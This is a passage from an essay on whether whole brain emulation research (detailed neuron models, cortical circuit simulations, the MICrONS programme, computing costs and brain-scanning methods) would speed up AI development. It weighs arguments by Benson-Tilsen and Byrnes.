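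Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how much difference this makes. They fed random incoming spikes to Hay's model and recorded the voltage and spikes it produced. They then trained artificial networks of different sizes to predict that output from the same input, millisecond by millisecond. They used the size of the smallest network that succeeded as a measure of the neuron's complexity.

A network with a single hidden unit was enough to model a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. For Hay's neuron, Beniaguev and colleagues found that fully connected networks failed at every size they tried. A temporal convolutional network, which slides filters along the time axis, worked with seven layers of 128 channels each. The journal version of the study (2021) gives a range of five to eight layers. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, one hidden layer of 128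 units did just as well, so most of the complexity came from those receptors.

ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the Hebrew University centre where the three worked, summarizes the result as one cortical neuron equalling 600 to 900 point neurons. This comparison is easy to over-read, because Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a simulation rather than a living cell. They also call their measure an upper bound, since a different kind of network might do the same job with far fewer parts, as one soon did.

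Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from pyramidal neurons in slices of human cortex and found a kind of calcium spike in their dendrites that nobody had described before. Unlike ordinary spikes, which are all or nothing, these were largest when the input just reached the threshold, and stronger input made them smaller.

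Such a branch can respond to input X alone or input Y alone but not to both together, an operation called exclusive or (XOR). A point neuron cannot compute XOR. If its weights for the two inputs are a and b and its threshold is θ, it fires for each input alone only if a > θ and b > θ, so a + b > 2θ. Since θ must be positive for the neuron to stay silent without input, a + b is also above θ, and the neuron fires when both inputs arrive.

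The recordings established the unusual spikes, but it was a computer model based on the recordings that demonstrated XOR. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* adds that only the upper branch in this model computes XOR, while the cell body fires for either input or both. A later modelling study, *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, found that the effect also depends on the timing of the inputs. AI developers would gain little from this particular trick, because a network needs only two extra point neurons to compute XOR.

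Human neurons do seem to be more complex than those of rats. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *FCI neuron TCNs*, released the networks behind a comparison of 12 rat and 12 human neuron models. They trained the same three-layer network to imitate each one and scored the neuron by how badly the network did. The score is

FCI = log₁₀(1000 (1 − AUC)) / 2,

where FCI stands for functional complexity index and AUC is the chance that the network rates a millisecond with a spike above one without. Every neuron in the test fired once a second on average, so 1000 (1 − AUC) is roughly the number of silent milliseconds per second that the network rated above the true spike. That number was between 2.4 and 3.2 for the rat neurons and between 4.3 and 7.2 for the human ones, which gives scores of 0.19–0.25 and 0.31–0.43. The abstract of *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally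 complex*, an earlier version of the study, attributes the difference mainly to the area and branching of human dendrites and to their NMDA receptors.

The university's announcement, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell* (2026), describes the work as a possible inspiration for AI built from more powerful units. Beniaguev and colleagues had expressed a similar hope in 2020, so transfer to AI was one of the stated aims of this line of research.

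### From a rat neuron to AI benchmarks

Beniaguev and colleagues published their simulated inputs and outputs along with their results, and invited others to find smaller networks that fitted the data. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes one such network, a unit designed to resemble a neuron's main parts.

The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron has a set of memory units that fade at different speeds. They stand for the slowly changing quantities inside a cell, such as its voltage or its calcium level. At every step, a small neural network combines the incoming signals with the present memories and proposes a change Δm to each one. The memory then becomes

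m_t = κ m_(t−1) + (1 − κ^λ) Δm,

where κ = exp(−1/τ) is the share of the old memory that survives one millisecond, τ is that memory's timescale, and λ controls how strongly new information counts. With a τ of 25 milliseconds, for example, a memory keeps about 96 per cent of its value from one step to the next. The neuron's output is a weighted sum of its memories.

The convolutional network built by Beniaguev and colleagues needed about 10 million adjustable parameters to reach the accuracy they had proposed as good enough. The ELM neuron needed about 53,000. A second version of the ELM neuron, which first added up neighbouring inputs in groups, roughly as a dendritic branch does, needed 8,104. This is more than a thousand times fewer than the original network, so much of the apparent complexity of a cortical neuron came from the choice of network used to imitate it.

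The fitted models also gave information about the neuron. To match it well, a model needed 10 to 20 memory units, some with timescales of at least 25 milliseconds, and strongly nonlinear interactions between its inputs.

Spieler and colleagues then tested the design on problems unrelated to rats. In the first test, the model received two spoken digits, converted into spikes by an artificial inner ear, and had to output their sum. An ELM neuron with 186,000 parameters consistently beat an LSTM, a standard network with memory, with 956,000. The second test was the Long Range Arena, a set of six tasks that require a model to connect distant parts of a long sequence. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Transformers are the type of network used in today's language models, and S4 and Mega are architectures designed for long sequences.

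| Task | ELM neuron | Transformer | S4 | Mega |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 49.6 | 42.4 | 87.3 | 90.4 |
| Pathfinder | 71.2 | 71.4 | 86.1 | 96.0 |
| Pathfinder-X | 77.3 | Failed | 88.1 | 98.0 |
| ListOps | 46.8 | 36.4 | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| Text | 80.3 | 64.3 | 76.0 | 90.4 |
| Retrieval | 84.9 | 57.5 | 87.1 | 91.3 |

Pathfinder-X is the hardest of the six tasks. The model receives a picture one pixel at a time, more than 16,000 in all, and has to decide whether a path connects two dots. The ELM neuron did this with roughly 100,000 parameters, compared with about 600,000 for the other models in the table. This was a good result for a single unit in 2023, but Mega, which was not designed by studying neurons, did better on every task.

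It is also hard to know how much of the result came from biology. For these tests, Spieler and colleagues kept the design but none of the parameters fitted to the rat neuron. They enlarged the model to 150 memory units for the Long Range Arena, chose timescales to suit the length of each task and trained it from scratch. They used backpropagation, which works out how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly, and they acknowledge that this method is not biologically plausible. Fading memory was already familiar in machine learning, and they trace it to networks from 1991. Adding up inputs by branch, the most distinctly biological feature, works only when neighbouring inputs belong together, so they left it out of most of the tests.

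The ELM neuron is therefore a real but modest case of transfer from a detailed neuron model to machine learning. It uses a design principle from that model, which makes it neuromorphic AI rather than a partial emulation.

### What came of it

Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) then connected many ELM neurons into networks. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, they asked whether a network with a fixed number of parameters should have many simple neurons or fewer complex ones. If each neuron has k_e parameters for its internal workings and k_c for its connections, a network with P parameters has N = P/(k_e + k_c) neurons.

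They trained networks on the spoken-digit task and on predicting the next character in 100 million bytes of Wikipedia text. The best networks had neurons of intermediate complexity. When they quadrupled the budget on the text task, the best configuration changed from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. Their explanation is that very simple neurons give noisy signals, while adding parameters to an already complex neuron eventually stops reducing the noise. Adding neurons also helps, but the neurons increasingly duplicate one another.

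Spieler, Martius and Levina conclude that simple units are not obviously the best default for machine learning. However, their main results all come from ELM networks, which are far smaller than commercial language models. Preliminary tests with transformers showed a similar trade-off, so developers who tune the size of a transformer's internal modules may already get part of the benefit without any neuroscience.

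*The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (Adorante, Spieler and Levina, September 2026) tested networks of ELM neurons in which each neuron received a narrow range of inputs, such as neighbouring sound frequencies, as sensory neurons usually do. These networks recognised spoken digits and hand gestures more accurately than networks with the same number of random connections. But the advantage shrank as the neurons became more complex, and for the digits it disappeared. This suggests that some of the brain's features are substitutes for each other, so a developer who had one of them would gain less from learning another.

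No leading AI system is known to use ELM neurons or any other unit derived from a detailed neuron model. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues compared designs inspired by dendrites with mainstream deep learning. They found some successes in narrow areas, including a motion-recognition system that matched mainstream vision models using about 90 per cent less training data. But systems made of point neurons still did better on large language and vision benchmarks.

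### Using one model many times

A model of one neuron could be very useful if it could be reused for other neurons in the brain. An emulation project could study one cell of each type in detail, copy the model for every cell of that type, and change only what differs between individuals, such as synapse strengths.

Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that in the network that imitates a neuron, only the first layer should change with learning, because it represents the synapses. The deeper layers, which describe how that type of cell combines its inputs, would stay fixed. The smallest ELM neuron that passed the accuracy test shows how small this fixed part might be. Of its 5,329 parameters, about 2,900 are weights on its inputs (45 branches with 65 inputs each), which leaves about 2,400 for everything else.

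Neuroscientists already reuse models in this way. Beniaguev and colleagues used Hay's neuron model unchanged, and *Linking canonical microcircuits and neuronal activity* gives its neurons the same conductances as an earlier model. Reuse also takes less computing time, since the trained network runs several orders of magnitude faster than the compartment model it imitates.

There are limits to how far a faithful emulation can reuse one neuron's model for other cells. The 12 human neurons compared by Aizenbud and colleagues had clearly different scores, even within the same layer of cortex, and a cell's shape affects what it computes. Two cells of the same type may also have different histories, and those differences matter more the longer the emulation has to stay accurate. A project would have to know which differences between cells it could ignore.

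An AI developer has a much easier task. One useful unit is enough, because the developer can make millions of copies and set the connections by training. The units don't have to match particular cells, and the developer doesn't need every cell type or anyone's synapses. A good neuron model could therefore be useful to a developer long before it was good enough for an emulation, which is the order the spillover argument predicts. The ELM neuron followed this order, although the benefit so far has been small.

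### Why a long-term model would matter more

Benson-Tilsen's example of a dangerous partial emulation was a very accurate *long-term* simulation of one neuron, and the time span is the important part. A millisecond model has the form

V(t+1) = f(V(t), w, input),

in which the synaptic strengths w never change. A model that stayed accurate for days would need a second equation:

w(t+1) = h(w(t), V(t), input, c),

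where c stands for the chemical signals that reach the cell from elsewhere. The function h contains the update rules. In a real neuron, w would have to cover more than synaptic strength, because ion channels, gene activity and the number of synapses change too. Hu and colleagues describe how dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, appear and disappear as an animal learns a new movement. New ones may form in clusters on a branch, which could help to keep one memory from interfering with another.

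Developers have less use for f than for h. Machine learning is already good at imitating a system's immediate responses from examples, as Beniaguev and colleagues showed. Developers also have plenty of units that work, but they lack the brain's method of learning. When an artificial network learns a new task, the changes to its weights often destroy what it had learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Animals keep learning throughout life with much less forgetting. A rule that explained this could be valuable even in a network of point neurons.

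The history of the ELM neuron also suggests how the rule might spread beyond emulation research. Hay's detailed model was slow and hard to interpret, but it could produce unlimited input-output examples. Other researchers used those examples to find a compact version that anyone could train. Given an equally good long-term model, the same procedure could reduce its update rules to a few thousand parameters, even if its builders never understood them. But finding h in the first place would take experiments far harder than the recordings used to build today's models.

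Even a complete rule for one neuron might not be enough to make a network learn. The rule would specify how the cell changes when a given chemical signal arrives, but other parts of the brain control when that signal arrives. Dopamine, for instance, can signal that something went better or worse than expected. Hu and colleagues suggest that the brain combines local changes in dendrites with such brain-wide signals, and they note that artificial networks limited to local learning rules have not yet matched backpropagation on large image and language tasks. This may be because researchers have been guessing at the rules, or because backpropagation works very well.

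### Simple units are already enough for strong AI

The best evidence against the importance of detailed neuron models is that AI has succeeded without them. The systems that proved VP ≠ VNP are built almost entirely from point neurons, so strong mathematical reasoning evidently does not require individual units to have any abilities that cortical neurons have and point neurons lack.

A group of simple units can do the work of one complex unit. If several hundred of them can imitate a cortical neuron, a developer who needs that ability can add units and train the network to use them. Mainstream designs also put their complexity into the connections between units. In a transformer, how much one part of a text influences another depends on the content of both, which makes the network as a whole far more flexible than its units.

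Better neuron models could still make AI cheaper to run. A human brain uses about 20 watts, while large AI models need megawatts. Hu and colleagues think dendrites help make the brain efficient by letting fewer neurons do the same work. They also warn that the energy savings may not carry over to ordinary graphics processors, which are built for large, dense calculations and gain little when most units are silent. A company would probably need different chips to get the savings, and would lose some of the advantages of hardware and software already suited to point neurons.

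AI companies have had free access to Beniaguev and colleagues' data since 2020 and to the ELM design since 2023. They have large budgets and strong reasons to try anything that might improve their models, and they can easily test a new unit in a small network. No leading system is known to use either the data or the design, which is fairly good evidence that millisecond models of neurons are of little use to these companies. It is much weaker evidence about long-term models, because nobody has yet built one for them to try.

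## Models of cortical circuits

A model of a cortical circuit is the most feared intermediate result of whole brain emulation research. It would include the connections between neurons, which a developer with only a good neuron model would still have to work out. A model of one piece of cortex might be enough, because many neuroscientists think the whole cortex consists of variations on a single circuit. If they are right, anyone with a good working model of that circuit could copy it, connect the copies and train the result.

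### Does the cortex repeat one circuit?

In the 1950s the American neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. When an electrode went straight down, neurons at every depth responded to the same kind of touch, but when it went in at a slant, the kind of touch they responded to changed abruptly every fraction of a millimetre. In 1978 he proposed that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation, and that one area handles vision and another hearing because they receive different inputs.

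Anatomy gives the idea some support. Most of the cortex has six layers, and the same broad classes of neuron appear throughout. The human cortex also looks much like that of other primates but with more neurons, which suggests that enlarging an existing design added a great deal of ability.

The more striking evidence comes from cortex that receives input from a different sense than usual. At MIT, Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The auditory cortex developed neurons tuned to the angle of a line, like those in visual cortex. When the researchers later showed the ferrets lights that only the rewired pathway could detect, they reacted as if they saw them. Similarly, the visual cortex of people who go blind early in life helps them read Braille.

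But the cortex varies a lot from area to area. The area that controls movement has almost no fourth layer. In monkeys, neurons at the front of the brain carry many times more dendritic spines than those in the main visual area. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared gene activity in a visual and a frontal area of the mouse cortex. The two areas shared most types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron appeared in only one area. The rewired ferrets also saw less sharply than normal ones, and the map of line angles in their auditory cortex was less orderly.

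Some neuroscientists reject the single-circuit idea. In 2005 Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of research on columns and concluded that nobody had found what columns are for. Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued in 2014 that the cortex probably uses a variety of basic computations.

The evidence supports a shared cortical plan with substantial local variation. It supports a shared way of learning more strongly than shared wiring, since in the ferret experiments one kind of tissue learned to do the job of another. Byrnes similarly thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm. If he is right, the update rules would be more useful to a developer than the wiring.

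### Microcolumns and larger blocks

The smallest candidate for the repeating unit is the microcolumn, a vertical string of roughly 80 to 100 neurons running through the layers of the cortex. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so it would contain about 160 to 200 million microcolumns.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* discusses a proposal to model one microcolumn in detail and copy the model across the cortex. People usually cite this proposal as a reason to think emulation will be easier than it looks. Benson-Tilsen argues that if one small model could stand in for the rest of the cortex, the model itself would be dangerous.

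A microcolumn is probably too small to work on its own. Its neurons' branches spread well beyond it, so most of their inputs come from outside. Modellers have therefore concentrated on blocks hundreds or thousands of times larger. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) mentions a simulated block with 80,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 300 million synapses, which ran on SpiNNaker, a computer designed for networks of spiking neurons. Researchers who speak of simulating a cortical microcircuit or column usually mean a block of this kind.

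### Blue Brain's block of rat cortex

The best-known attempt to model a cortical circuit came from the Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram started in Switzerland in 2005. In 2015, Markram and colleagues published a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from a young rat. It had about 31,000 neurons, which they sorted into 207 types by shape and electrical behaviour.

Nobody had mapped the wiring of such a block, so the team calculated it. They traced the shapes of real neurons under a microscope and packed copies of them into a virtual block. A program found the places where one neuron's fibre passed close enough to another's branches to form a synapse. It found far too many, so it deleted candidates until the numbers agreed with laboratory measurements. This left about 8 million connected pairs of neurons and 37 million synapses, or between four and five per pair on average.

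The model reproduced several laboratory results that the team had not tuned it to match. Its neurons also switched between firing together and firing more independently, depending on the level of calcium around them. These were successes for a model assembled from scattered measurements. But its synapses changed only briefly with use, so it could not form lasting memories, and it did not perform any task. It emulated a typical block, and its wiring did not match that of any particular rat.

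A later version reached 4.2 million neurons. In 2009, Markram said that a human brain could be built within ten years. Some of his aims became part of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which had a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but notes that several of its original goals proved harder than expected.

The 2015 model has been public for more than a decade, but AI developers have shown little interest in it, apart from a company that Markram founded to build AI on such models. This may be because a circuit that cannot learn is of little use to them.

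### Training a model of mouse visual cortex

The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, built a model of the mouse's main visual area that others managed to train. The model, which Yazan Billeh and colleagues published in 2020, had about 231,000 neurons. About 52,000 detailed neurons formed the core, and 179,000 simpler ones surrounded it so that the core would not behave like tissue with a cut edge. A separate program turned films into the spikes that the cortex would receive from the eye through the thalamus.

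Billeh and colleagues used published experiments to set the probability that two kinds of neuron connect, then adjusted the strengths of the connections until the model's firing resembled recordings from awake mice. They also built a version with the same wiring but only point neurons. It produced similar firing rates, so the detailed neurons made little difference for this purpose.

In 2022 Guozhang Chen, Franz Scherr and Wolfgang Maass of Graz University of Technology trained the point-neuron version on five visual tasks, including recognising handwritten digits and reporting whether a picture had changed after a short gap. They used backpropagation, which needs smooth changes. Because a spike is all or nothing, they substituted a smooth curve for it when calculating how to adjust each connection.

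The trained model did all five tasks and handled noisy images better than a conventional image-recognition network. Chen, Scherr and Maass suggested it could serve as a blueprint for more energy-efficient vision hardware.

This is the closest published example of the feared sequence. One group built a cortical circuit to understand the mouse and released it freely, and within two years another group had trained it to do useful things. It also shows that people can train a copied circuit without first copying the brain's own learning rules. However, the tasks were easy by the standards of machine learning in 2022, and the training method, backpropagation, came from AI. Backpropagation can teach many kinds of network to recognise digits, including some with random wiring. The result is therefore good evidence that people can reuse a cortical model, but weak evidence that they would gain much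 from it.

### What IARPA wanted from MICrONS

IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, set up a large programme called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) to improve AI by studying the cortex. Researchers were to find out how a cubic millimetre of cortex represents information, transforms it and learns, and then build those principles into software. IARPA wanted machines that could learn a new category from a single example, find groups in unlabelled data and pick out the objects in a scene about as well as a person.

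In 2016 it chose three teams, and the largest dataset came from one that included Baylor College of Medicine, Princeton and the Allen Institute. The team filmed the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex for around two hours while the animal watched videos, then mapped the same tissue by electron microscopy. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Schons gives the cost as $100 million, most of it for the map.

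The main results appeared in 2025 and were a major advance for neuroscience. In one study, Eric Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network on recordings from several mice and then fitted it to new mice with little extra data. The network predicted how individual neurons would respond to kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as fields of moving dots. It used standard machine-learning components and did not follow the mapped wiring, so in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms it simulated the cortex rather than emulating it.

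In another of the 2025 studies, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used the map to look for a wiring rule and found that neurons with similar preferences connect more often than their positions alone would predict. The same rule appeared in artificial networks they trained on a simple image task, though they had not built it in. A developer who learned this rule from the mouse would therefore be learning something that ordinary training already finds.

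Machine learning gained a little from MICrONS. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues trained an image classifier that also had to represent two pictures similarly if they produced similar activity in a mouse's visual cortex. This made it better at classifying noisy pictures and pictures altered to fool it. The method used recordings of neural activity, not the programme's wiring map. No leading AI system is known to depend on MICrONS's findings about the cortex, but the programme relied heavily on AI to trace neurons and predict their responses.

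MICrONS is the best available test of whether data from a cortical circuit leads quickly to better AI, because IARPA funded it for that purpose. But the test was incomplete. The first public version of the full map came out in 2021, five years after IARPA picked its teams, so much of the work on algorithms had to go ahead without it. MICrONS also mostly measured things other than the cortex's learning rules, which IARPA had asked for. A map and two hours of recorded activity reveal little about how synapses change over days.

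### The computing cost

Computing power would not stop anyone from running a block of this size. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a moderately detailed kind of emulation, in which each neuron has five compartments and each synapse changes briefly with use. It needs about 3.45 million operations a second per neuron and 80,000 per synapse. For Blue Brain's block, this gives

31,000 × 3,450,000 + 37,000,000 × 80,000 ≈ 0.11 × 10^12 + 2.96 × 10^12 ≈ 3.1 × 10^12 operations a second.

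Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI, can do about 67 × 10^12 operations a second of the relevant kind, so simulating the block would use about 5 per cent of its capacity. The table extends this estimate to larger pieces of tissue, assuming that the simulations run at natural speed and the GPUs work at full efficiency.

| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Operations a second | H100 GPUs |
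|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain's rat block | 31,000 | 37 million | 3.1 × 10^12 | 0.05 |
| Block run on SpiNNaker | 80,000 | 300 million | 2.4 × 10^13 | 0.4 |
| MICrONS block | 120,000 | 523 million | 4.2 × 10^13 | 0.6 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 2.1 × 10^15 | 32 |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 170 trillion | 1.4 × 10^19 | About 200,000 |

Synapses account for nearly all the computation, so more detailed neurons would add less than one might expect. If every neuron in the rat block had 200 compartments instead of five, the total would rise only to about 7 × 10^12. Other estimates are lower. Schons's guide, for example, gives 1 to 10 million operations a second for a neuron and its synapses, compared with about 100 million here.

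Real programs fall well short of full efficiency because spikes are small messages that arrive irregularly at scattered places in memory. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion very simple neurons on a Chinese supercomputer. (This is a different team from Jianfeng Feng's at Fudan.) The program sustained 24 × 10^15 operations a second, about 1 per cent of the processors' theoretical peak. At that efficiency, a single H100 would run the rat block at about a quarter of its natural speed, which would still be good enough for a small laboratory.

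Software could also avoid most of the arithmetic by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* accounts for this saving and for the extra computation that long-term learning requires, and estimates that a human brain would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. The limit would then be the memory needed to hold the state of every synapse. The rat block would need about one gigabyte of the 80 on an H100.

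All these figures are for running a circuit, and training it would take more computation. The figures in the table are also for synapses that form no lasting memories. Nobody knows how much computation faithful rules for updating synapses would add, because those rules are still unknown.

### Enlarging a mouse cortex

Benson-Tilsen fears that developers would enlarge an emulated mouse cortex and train it. A frozen model of the whole mouse cortex already exists. Researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions announced that they had simulated it at rest on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku (*One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, 2025). The model had 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, and ran on more than 145,000 of Fugaku's nodes.

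If a developer made the cortex a thousand times larger, it would have 9 billion neurons, more than half as many as a human cortex. By the figures in the table, it would need about 32,000 H100s at full efficiency, but close to 3 million at the efficiency Feng and colleagues achieved. A large AI company could afford 32,000 H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that one such company, xAI, had already assembled a cluster of 100,000. Needing 3 million would be a serious obstacle, at least until someone wrote better software.

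The developer would also have to decide how to connect the new tissue. Distant parts of a cortex communicate through long fibres, and a mouse's wiring doesn't show how to arrange them in a cortex a thousand times larger. A larger cortex would not guarantee human-like intelligence either, since the long-finned pilot whale has roughly twice as many cortical neurons as a person. And because a cortex doesn't supply innate drives, the developer would have to choose what the system should learn to pursue. That step is easy for a company used to training AI, and because the developer chooses the goals, the system might have a brain's abilities without an animal's motives.

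CerebroSim shows that copying the brain achieves little by itself. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 small regions, gave each a simple layered circuit, and used brain scans to set how strongly the regions connect. The program draws the synapses at random from a statistical distribution. To save memory, it can discard them and regenerate the same ones whenever a neuron fires. This works only because the synapses never change and so contain nothing the network has learned. Feng and colleagues left out long-term learning because they judged the biological evidence too thin to set its parameters across a whole brain. The model is meant for studying resting activity and epilepsy, and it shows no sign of intelligence.

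In the 2026 discussion under Benson-Tilsen's essay, Byrnes replied that a new brain map would reveal little about the cortex that AI developers could not already find. Neuroscientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. Thousands of small studies have each examined the receptors and function of one recurring pattern of connections. Atlases record which genes are active in every type of cell in the mouse cortex, and MICrONS has added a wiring map. Byrnes thinks a whole-brain map is very unlikely to show anything about a cortical column that some small laboratory has not already measured. A map also would not show how the cortex learns.

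Benson-Tilsen accepted that the existence of good MICrONS data is somewhat relevant. But he suggested that human cortex might differ enough from mouse cortex to give developers new ideas, or to make even a poor copy powerful once trained. Mapping alone is not his main concern, but he thinks publishing a whole-brain map would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about maps. If a wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of cortex were enough to produce powerful AI, there would probably be some sign of it by now, because the MICrONS data are free and AI companies have good reason to study them. A human map might contain surprises, but that is a guess, and the similarity between human cortex and that of other mammals makes it less likely.

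His reply is less reassuring about a project that tries to emulate a working mouse cortex. The published studies describe thousands of separate facts, but nobody has yet combined them into a circuit that learns as the cortex does. An emulation project would have to do that, and its researchers would have to find any missing update rules. Byrnes himself considers this knowledge dangerous. On this account, a project that only maps the cortex poses a small risk, but the risk is much larger if the project also tracks how cortical synapses change as an animal learns and builds those changes into a running model.

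## Brain scanning and wiring maps

The scanning method affects how much of a brain a laboratory can map and which molecules it can detect. Both influence what an AI developer could learn from the result.

### From tissue to map

Technicians first pump a fixative through the animal's blood vessels, which locks proteins in place before they decay. To prepare the tissue for an electron microscope, they then stain it with heavy metals that make the membranes visible, set it in resin and cut it into sections about 30 nanometres thick. They can lose only a few sections, because each missing section leaves a gap in every fibre that ran through it.

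Ordinary light microscopes can't separate points closer than 200 to 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to follow the thinnest fibres. Expansion microscopy gets round this by enlarging the tissue. *Nanoscale Imaging of Biological Tissues* describes the usual procedure. Technicians anchor the molecules they want to image to a swellable gel, break down the tissue's own structure with enzymes or chemicals, and add water. The gel expands four to five times in every direction and carries the anchored molecules with it. A microscope with a limit of about 300 nanometres can then resolve details of about 70 nanometres.

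That is still too coarse for a full wiring map. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, solved the problem with LICONN, a method that expands mouse brain tissue twice. One gel enlarges the tissue about fourfold, a second stops it from shrinking back, and a third enlarges it again, to about 16 times its original width. The team then dyes all the protein in the sample. In the expanded tissue, a standard microscope can resolve about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth.

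The microscope images one small tile at a time, and software joins the tiles. Tavakoli and colleagues imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, using 132 overlapping tiles. They traced the cells with a flood-filling network, an AI program that starts at a point inside a cell and spreads outwards until it detects the membrane. Such programs sometimes break one neuron into fragments or merge two neurons, so that each appears to have the other's connections.

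People then have to proofread the result. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, proofreading the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take about 245 million hours, or more than 120,000 working years.

LICONN images are clear enough for people to trace well. Two trained tracers followed 37 stretches of axon (a neuron's output fibre), 0.88 millimetres in total, and made one error. But a single mouse neuron's axon can run for several centimetres. At the same rate, about 1.1 errors per millimetre, tracing 5 centimetres would produce about 55 errors, although a single observed error is too few to establish a reliable rate.

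E11 Bio, a non-profit in California, wants to remove most of the proofreading by giving each neuron a protein barcode. Viruses carry genes for different marker proteins into the neurons at random, so each cell makes its own combination. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow 2^18 (about 262,000) combinations. If damage interrupts a fibre, software can look for the same combination on the other side of the gap. The viruses have to reach the neurons while the animal is alive, which would make the method hard to use on a human brain.

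### Resolution, speed and molecules

A third approach uses X-rays, which pass through thick tissue, so researchers can photograph a block from many angles and reconstruct its interior without slicing it. Carles Bosch and colleagues reached a resolution of 38 nanometres in mouse brain this way, enough to identify synapses. However, the X-rays damage the tissue, and a suitable beam comes from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that many laboratories share.

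The table compares the three methods. The electron microscopy times assume a fast instrument with many beams, which records 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 10 nanometres wide, every second. The LICONN time is scaled up from the 6.5-hour run.

| Method | Finest detail | Time for one microscope to image 1 mm³ | Equipment | Specific molecules shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | A few nanometres across, about 30 in depth | Two to four months | $0.5–10 million per microscope | One or two per section, with special labels |
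| Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | About 20 nanometres across, 50 in depth | More than nine months | A few hundred thousand dollars per microscope | Four to six per pass, up to about 20 with repeated staining |
| X-ray imaging | About 40 nanometres | Not yet shown at this scale | Shared synchrotron | None with standard stains |

LICONN is slower per microscope but uses cheaper instruments, and it could be made faster. Some light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane at once, already record voxels 56 times as fast, but not yet at the resolution needed to trace every neuron.

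Its main advantage is protein labelling, shown in the last column, since *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* identifies the lack of protein labels as a limit on using existing maps to build models. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled particular synaptic proteins and trained a network to predict where such proteins lie from the general protein stain alone. According to the McGovern Institute, Davy Deng, the MIT student who works on emulating the worm, wants to supplement the wiring diagram with the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

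### How much tissue groups have scanned

Nobody has come close to scanning a whole mammalian brain at this resolution. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres. In 2025 Sung Yun Park and colleagues at E11 Bio described a barcoded block of about 0.01 cubic millimetres from the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. They found that barcodes made automatic tracing of the labelled neurons eight times more accurate.

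Eon Systems, the start-up behind the simulated fly, has imaged much more. In about March 2026, its website listed a total of 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, imaged using expansion microscopy with 16-nanometre voxels. Eon says this is 47 per cent of all the neural tissue anyone has scanned, and that it scans one cubic millimetre a month and is getting faster. At that speed, a whole mouse brain would take about 42 years, so Eon would have to scan about 20 times faster to finish within two years. These figures cover only imaging, and Eon gives none for neurons traced and checked.

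Slicing a whole brain has become less of an obstacle. Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times that Forrest Collman and colleagues at the Allen Institute had learned to cut an entire mouse brain into microscopically thin sections. Collman still considered a human brain out of reach.

### Why useful pieces come first

A scanner works through a brain block by block, so anyone who can scan a whole brain in a reasonable time can scan a small piece very quickly. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so a laboratory that could scan all of it in ten years could scan a cubic millimetre in less than five minutes and a whole mouse brain in about a day and a half.

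The laboratory would also have to test its method on many small blocks of tissue and on whole animal brains before attempting a whole human brain, because scanning destroys the tissue. If the team found afterwards that it had used the wrong stain, it could not start again with the same brain. Each test would produce data that others might use.

A map of a block of brain tissue is less useful if the circuit extends beyond the block. Many of the synapses in a cubic millimetre of cortex belong to axons from neurons outside it, and the map can't show what those neurons do. This may not matter to a developer interested in local cortical circuits, but it is a bigger problem for someone studying how the brain produces thirst or affection, because the relevant signals can come from several distant regions.

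### Byrnes's case for wiring maps

In 2023 Steven Byrnes argued that better brain mapping would, on balance, make advanced AI safer. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum, and a steering subsystem, which supplies innate drives and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks a wiring map would reveal a great deal about the steering subsystem but little of importance about the learning subsystem.

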